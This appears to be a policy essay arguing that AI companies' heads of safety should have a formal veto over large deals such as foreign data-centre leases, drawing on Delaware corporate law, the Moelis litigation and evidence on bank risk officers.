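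Jonas Schuett, who studies risk management at AI companies, has adapted a model common in banking called the three lines of defence. Research and product teams are responsible for the risks of their own work. A separate risk team advises and challenges them. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs and report to the board, which may have its own risk committee. For a foreign data centre, the infrastructure team would judge whether the site was secure, the safety team would test that judgment, and the auditors would later check that the safety team had tested it properly. Schuett writes about risks from AI systems, but banks use the same structure for loans, so it could extend to contracts, though it doesn't include a veto unless the company adds one.

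Few AI companies have published anything like this structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from high-risk industries. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. Anthropic scored highest for a risk officer, at 75%, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Only G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee of managers. The scores cover only what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, so most companies can write a go/no-go rule if they choose to.

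### Legal routes in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors manage a company's business unless the law or the company's charter (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. A safety team's veto takes some power away from the directors, so either they have to grant it or the company has to use an exception in the law or its charter.

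The quickest way to create a sign-off right is a board resolution that forbids executives from signing certain contracts without the head of safety's written approval. The resolution doesn't need a shareholder vote, but it binds only the executives, and the directors can cancel it at their next meeting.

The board could also give the decision to a committee, which can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, including the power to refuse a lease. Only directors can be members, so the head of safety would have to join the board to vote. A committee can't approve mergers or other steps that the law reserves for shareholders. The board also sets the committee's authority, so it can usually take that authority back.

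A charter provision lasts longer, because directors can't change the charter without a shareholder vote. The charter can also transfer some of the board's powers to a non-director. For example, it could provide that no data-centre contract above $5 billion is valid until the head of safety approves it. The statute transfers duties along with powers. A head of safety who held such a veto would therefore probably owe the company some of a director's duties, and shareholders might sue her for misusing it.

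OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust already use special classes of shares to choose directors. Delaware law also allows a company's charter to give a director elected by such a class extra votes on particular matters. On a board of seven, for example, a safety director could have six votes on large contracts while the other directors have one each. If approval always took seven of the 12 votes, the other six directors couldn't approve a contract without her, and she would need the support of at least one of them. Only the class that elected her could remove her without cause.

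The last route is a contract between the company and a shareholder, which is how investors usually get their consent rights. Until recently it was unclear how much power a Delaware company could give away in such a contract.

### The Moelis case

Ken Moelis, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, signed an agreement with the bank in 2014, shortly before it went public. The agreement gave him a veto over many of the company's decisions, including issuing shares and taking on debt above a certain amount, according to Croke Fairchild's *Implications of decision in West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis* (2024).

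A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down most of the rights because they took too much power from the board and were not in the charter. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) notes that most or all of them would have been valid in the charter.

Delaware's legislature reacted within months by amending the Delaware Code. Since 1 August 2024, the Code has allowed a company to sign a contract with a current or prospective shareholder that requires "the approval or consent of 1 or more persons or bodies" before the company takes specified actions. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter or that would be illegal even if the charter contained it.

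On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling and restored Moelis's vetoes. It held that the pension fund had sued too late, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains, and did not decide whether the vetoes had been valid under the old law. The three-year limit would not have applied if the rights had been void, meaning that the company had no lawful way to adopt them. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) sets out this test. Because Moelis & Company could have put the rights in its charter, they were at most voidable, and shareholders have to challenge a voidable act within the time limit.

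An AI company can therefore probably create a safety veto by contract, as long as the other party is a shareholder or is about to become one. The person whose consent is required apparently does not have to be that shareholder. For example, Anthropic could agree with its trust, which holds shares, not to enter any large lease without the head of safety's approval. OpenAI could make the same agreement with its nonprofit. The two already have a contract on safety and security, which California required in 2025, and they could extend it to cover deals.

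Whoever signs the contract with the company can usually agree to waive it, so a trust with no financial stake would be a better choice than an investor who wants faster growth. The contract should also let a court forbid the company to sign a deal, because damages are a weak remedy when nobody can calculate the loss from a skipped safety review. Shareholders could still sue over particular uses of a veto. The Supreme Court said that they may challenge how a company applies such a right even after the deadline for challenging the right itself has passed. For example, a shareholder might have a case if a head of safety blocked a lease because of a personal grudge.

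### A clause for a $50 billion data centre

Suppose an AI company wants to rent a data centre abroad for ten years, at $5 billion a year, from a landlord that the host government controls. The company has a sign-off clause in its charter, and a contract with an independent safety trust that repeats it. (The company, the deal and all the numbers are invented.)

The clause covers any contract worth more than $5 billion. Linked contracts signed within a year count as one, so executives can't avoid the clause by splitting a lease into ten smaller ones. A size threshold would miss some dangerous deals, so the clause also covers a contract of any value that would put the company's best model weights abroad, give a government access to its models, or give a partner a say over its releases or mergers. The lease qualifies on size alone. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 would have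 qualified only because of the merger provision that Dario Amodei found in the deal.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Executives start exclusive talks with the landlord and tell the head of safety and two cleared colleagues |
| 10 | The three receive a complete file, and a 30-day clock starts |
| 40 | Last day for the head of safety to approve, approve with conditions or refuse |
| 47 | First day on which directors may vote to override a refusal made on day 40 |
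| Before signing | The three check the final text, with five working days for any change to the terms they reviewed |

The file contains the draft contract, the security plan for the site, the names of the landlord's owners, a list of who else can enter the building or rent chips there, the payment schedule and the exit terms. It leaves out rival bids and the highest price the negotiators would accept. The safety staff can hire their own lawyers and security consultants from a budget that executives can't cut.

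If the head of safety does not answer by day 40, the lease stays on hold and the decision passes to a committee of independent directors, which has a week to decide. This prevents the safety team from blocking a deal by not responding.

Part of the review is about money. The company earns $3 billion a month, spends $1 billion on staff and other costs, and pays $1.5 billion for compute it already rents. It has $4 billion of spare cash. The safety team wants to know whether it could afford to halt its largest training runs and new releases for six months, and assumes that such a pause would cost it 30% of its revenue. Without the new lease, it would lose $0.4 billion a month, or $2.4 billion in all, which it can afford. The lease adds about $0.42 billion a month, so the pause would cost

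$$6 \times (1 + 1.5 + 0.42 - 0.7 \times 3) \approx 4.9 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The company would run out of cash in the fifth month. It could avoid this by securing the right to suspend payments for half of the new capacity during a safety pause. The cost would then fall to about $3.7 billion, just within its reserves.

The head of safety refuses the draft because the company couldn't afford a pause and the landlord's engineers could enter the rooms that hold the chips. She has to put the refusal in writing, with her evidence and the changes that would satisfy her. The clause allows refusal on only four grounds: the security of the weights, other people's use of the chips, a partner's power over the company's models, and the company's ability to pause. She can't refuse over high rent or her dislike of the host government.

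After further negotiation, the landlord agrees to let the company suspend payments in return for slightly higher rent, but insists on access for its own engineers. The company can now keep its best models off the site, look for another site, or ask the directors to override the refusal.

The chief executive can't override the head of safety's refusal, but three-quarters of the independent directors can, after waiting a week and hearing from her without executives in the room. Directors who have a financial interest in the landlord can't vote. The head of safety can therefore block the executives, but she can only make it hard for the board to proceed. If the company wanted her refusal to bind the board too, it could allow only the trust to lift the refusal.

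Executives might also sign the lease without asking anyone, and a landlord who didn't know the company's internal rules could then argue that it was binding. To prevent this, the lease provides that it takes effect only when the landlord receives either the head of safety's approval or notice of an override. The check of the final text guards against late changes like the one Amodei found in 2019.

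If the directors override her, the trust receives the full refusal within a week. When the company announces the lease, it must also disclose that its head of safety refused, what her grounds were, which directors overrode her and why. It can keep details of the site's defences secret. Every year it publishes how many deals the team reviewed, how many changed as a result, how many it refused and how many refusals the board overrode. For a year after any refusal, the company can't dismiss the head of safety or cut her pay without the trust's consent.

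### Evidence from banks

Banks have long had staff review deals, since every loan is one. Under the European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance, a bank's head of risk management should be able to challenge decisions by managers and the board, and the bank should document the grounds for any objection. Banks don't have to give this person a veto, but if a bank grants one over decisions made below board level, such as a loan or an investment, it should define the veto's scope, how it can be appealed and the board's role in appeals. Risk staff should also assess exceptional transactions and report to the board before it decides. The invented clause follows much the same pattern.

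*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, is the best-known study of whether strong risk officers help. They scored the risk management of just over 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid managers and was paid well relative to the chief executive. An experienced and active risk committee on the board also raised the score. During the 2008 crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns and less tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses). Higher scores were also associated with lower tail risk from 1995 to 2010.

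Who a safety team reports to may also matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. At OpenAI, the safety teams report to a vice president who is also responsible for research.

Both studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements, so they can't show that strong risk officers caused the better results. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well even with a weaker officer. The studies support giving a head of safety high rank, good pay and direct access to the board, but because neither measured vetoes, they provide much less support for adding a right to refuse deals.

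Some of the banks' experience applies poorly to AI companies. Banks can estimate losses on a loan from decades of defaults, while nobody has comparable data on how a data-centre contract changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. A bank's risk officer also has the backing of a regulator. Bank shareholders have a reason to want a strong risk officer because they lose money when loans go bad, but if thieves copied a model's weights and used them to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no shares in the company.

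The financial part of the review carries over much better. Banks regularly run stress tests to calculate whether they would survive a specified disaster, such as a deep recession. An AI company's finance staff could do the same kind of calculation for a six-month pause, using figures they already have.

### Objections to a staff veto

Safety researchers mostly know little about leases and loans, so they might block good deals or miss bad ones. This is a strong objection to letting them judge a whole deal, but under the clause they would judge only four subjects. They know more than the negotiators about two of these, the security of weights and partners' power over models. On the other two they can hire help, as Jasmine Wang wanted OpenAI to do with its Pentagon contract. They can also withhold approval until executives produce evidence, as Aghion and Tirole suggest. The objection remains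 strong for ordinary loans and share sales that give the investor no special rights. Consultation is probably enough for those, as long as somebody checks that the company could still afford a pause.

Another fair objection is that an employee should not be able to overrule directors. Shareholders can sue directors or vote them out, and nobody elected the head of safety. Making her a corporate officer would help, because officers also owe legal duties to the company. The override would help too, because it leaves the final decision with the directors but makes them take it openly. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a report from an employee with relevant expertise, so directors who approve a site that the head of safety has cleared can cite her report if something goes wrong. If they override her, they will need other evidence that the site was safe.

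A better reply is that directors answer mainly to shareholders, who gain from a deal that raises profits but bear only part of the harm if it makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's directors are a partial exception because they must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions.

Companies will worry most about losing deals to less careful rivals. Much of the review can run alongside ordinary negotiations, so it might delay the $50 billion lease by two weeks. If that delay creates a 5% chance that a rival takes the site, and the next-best site would cost $2 billion more, the expected cost is $100 million, or 0.2% of the rent. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether a foreign government could copy the weights. If chips are so scarce that losing the site would set the company back a year, the expected cost could be many times higher, and the company might sensibly shorten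 the review.

Rushing a deal to meet a deadline can also be a mistake. The sign-off clause would have covered OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which gave a government access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not have signed it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Waiting might have lost OpenAI the work to Anthropic or Google, but OpenAI had to reopen the contract within days anyway.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up, so that the first to agree isn't at a disadvantage. A similar agreement on deals could raise antitrust problems, so a company could more safely adopt the clause alone and accept the small disadvantage.

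The hardest objection to answer is that companies will appoint people who never refuse. A reader who replied to Akash's post pointed out that a veto changes who gets the job. The realistic comparison is between a compliant person with a veto and a more cautious or perceptive person without one. Suppose the cautious person would spot 80% of dangerous deals and persuade executives to drop half of those, which stops 40%. A compliant person with a veto who spots only 30% stops at most 30%. In this example, the veto is an improvement only if its holder would spot and refuse more than 40% of the dangerous deals.

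Who appoints the head of safety therefore matters about as much as whether she has a veto. If the chief executive chooses her, a veto might even make things worse. An independent trust or a committee of outside directors would have less reason to prefer someone compliant, particularly if they appoint her for a fixed term and pay her in cash instead of shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension, and the same questions apply to a head of safety. They also want somebody to review a supervisor's decisions not to act. For deals, outside evaluators could review a few approved contracts each year and judge whether the head of safety should have refused them.
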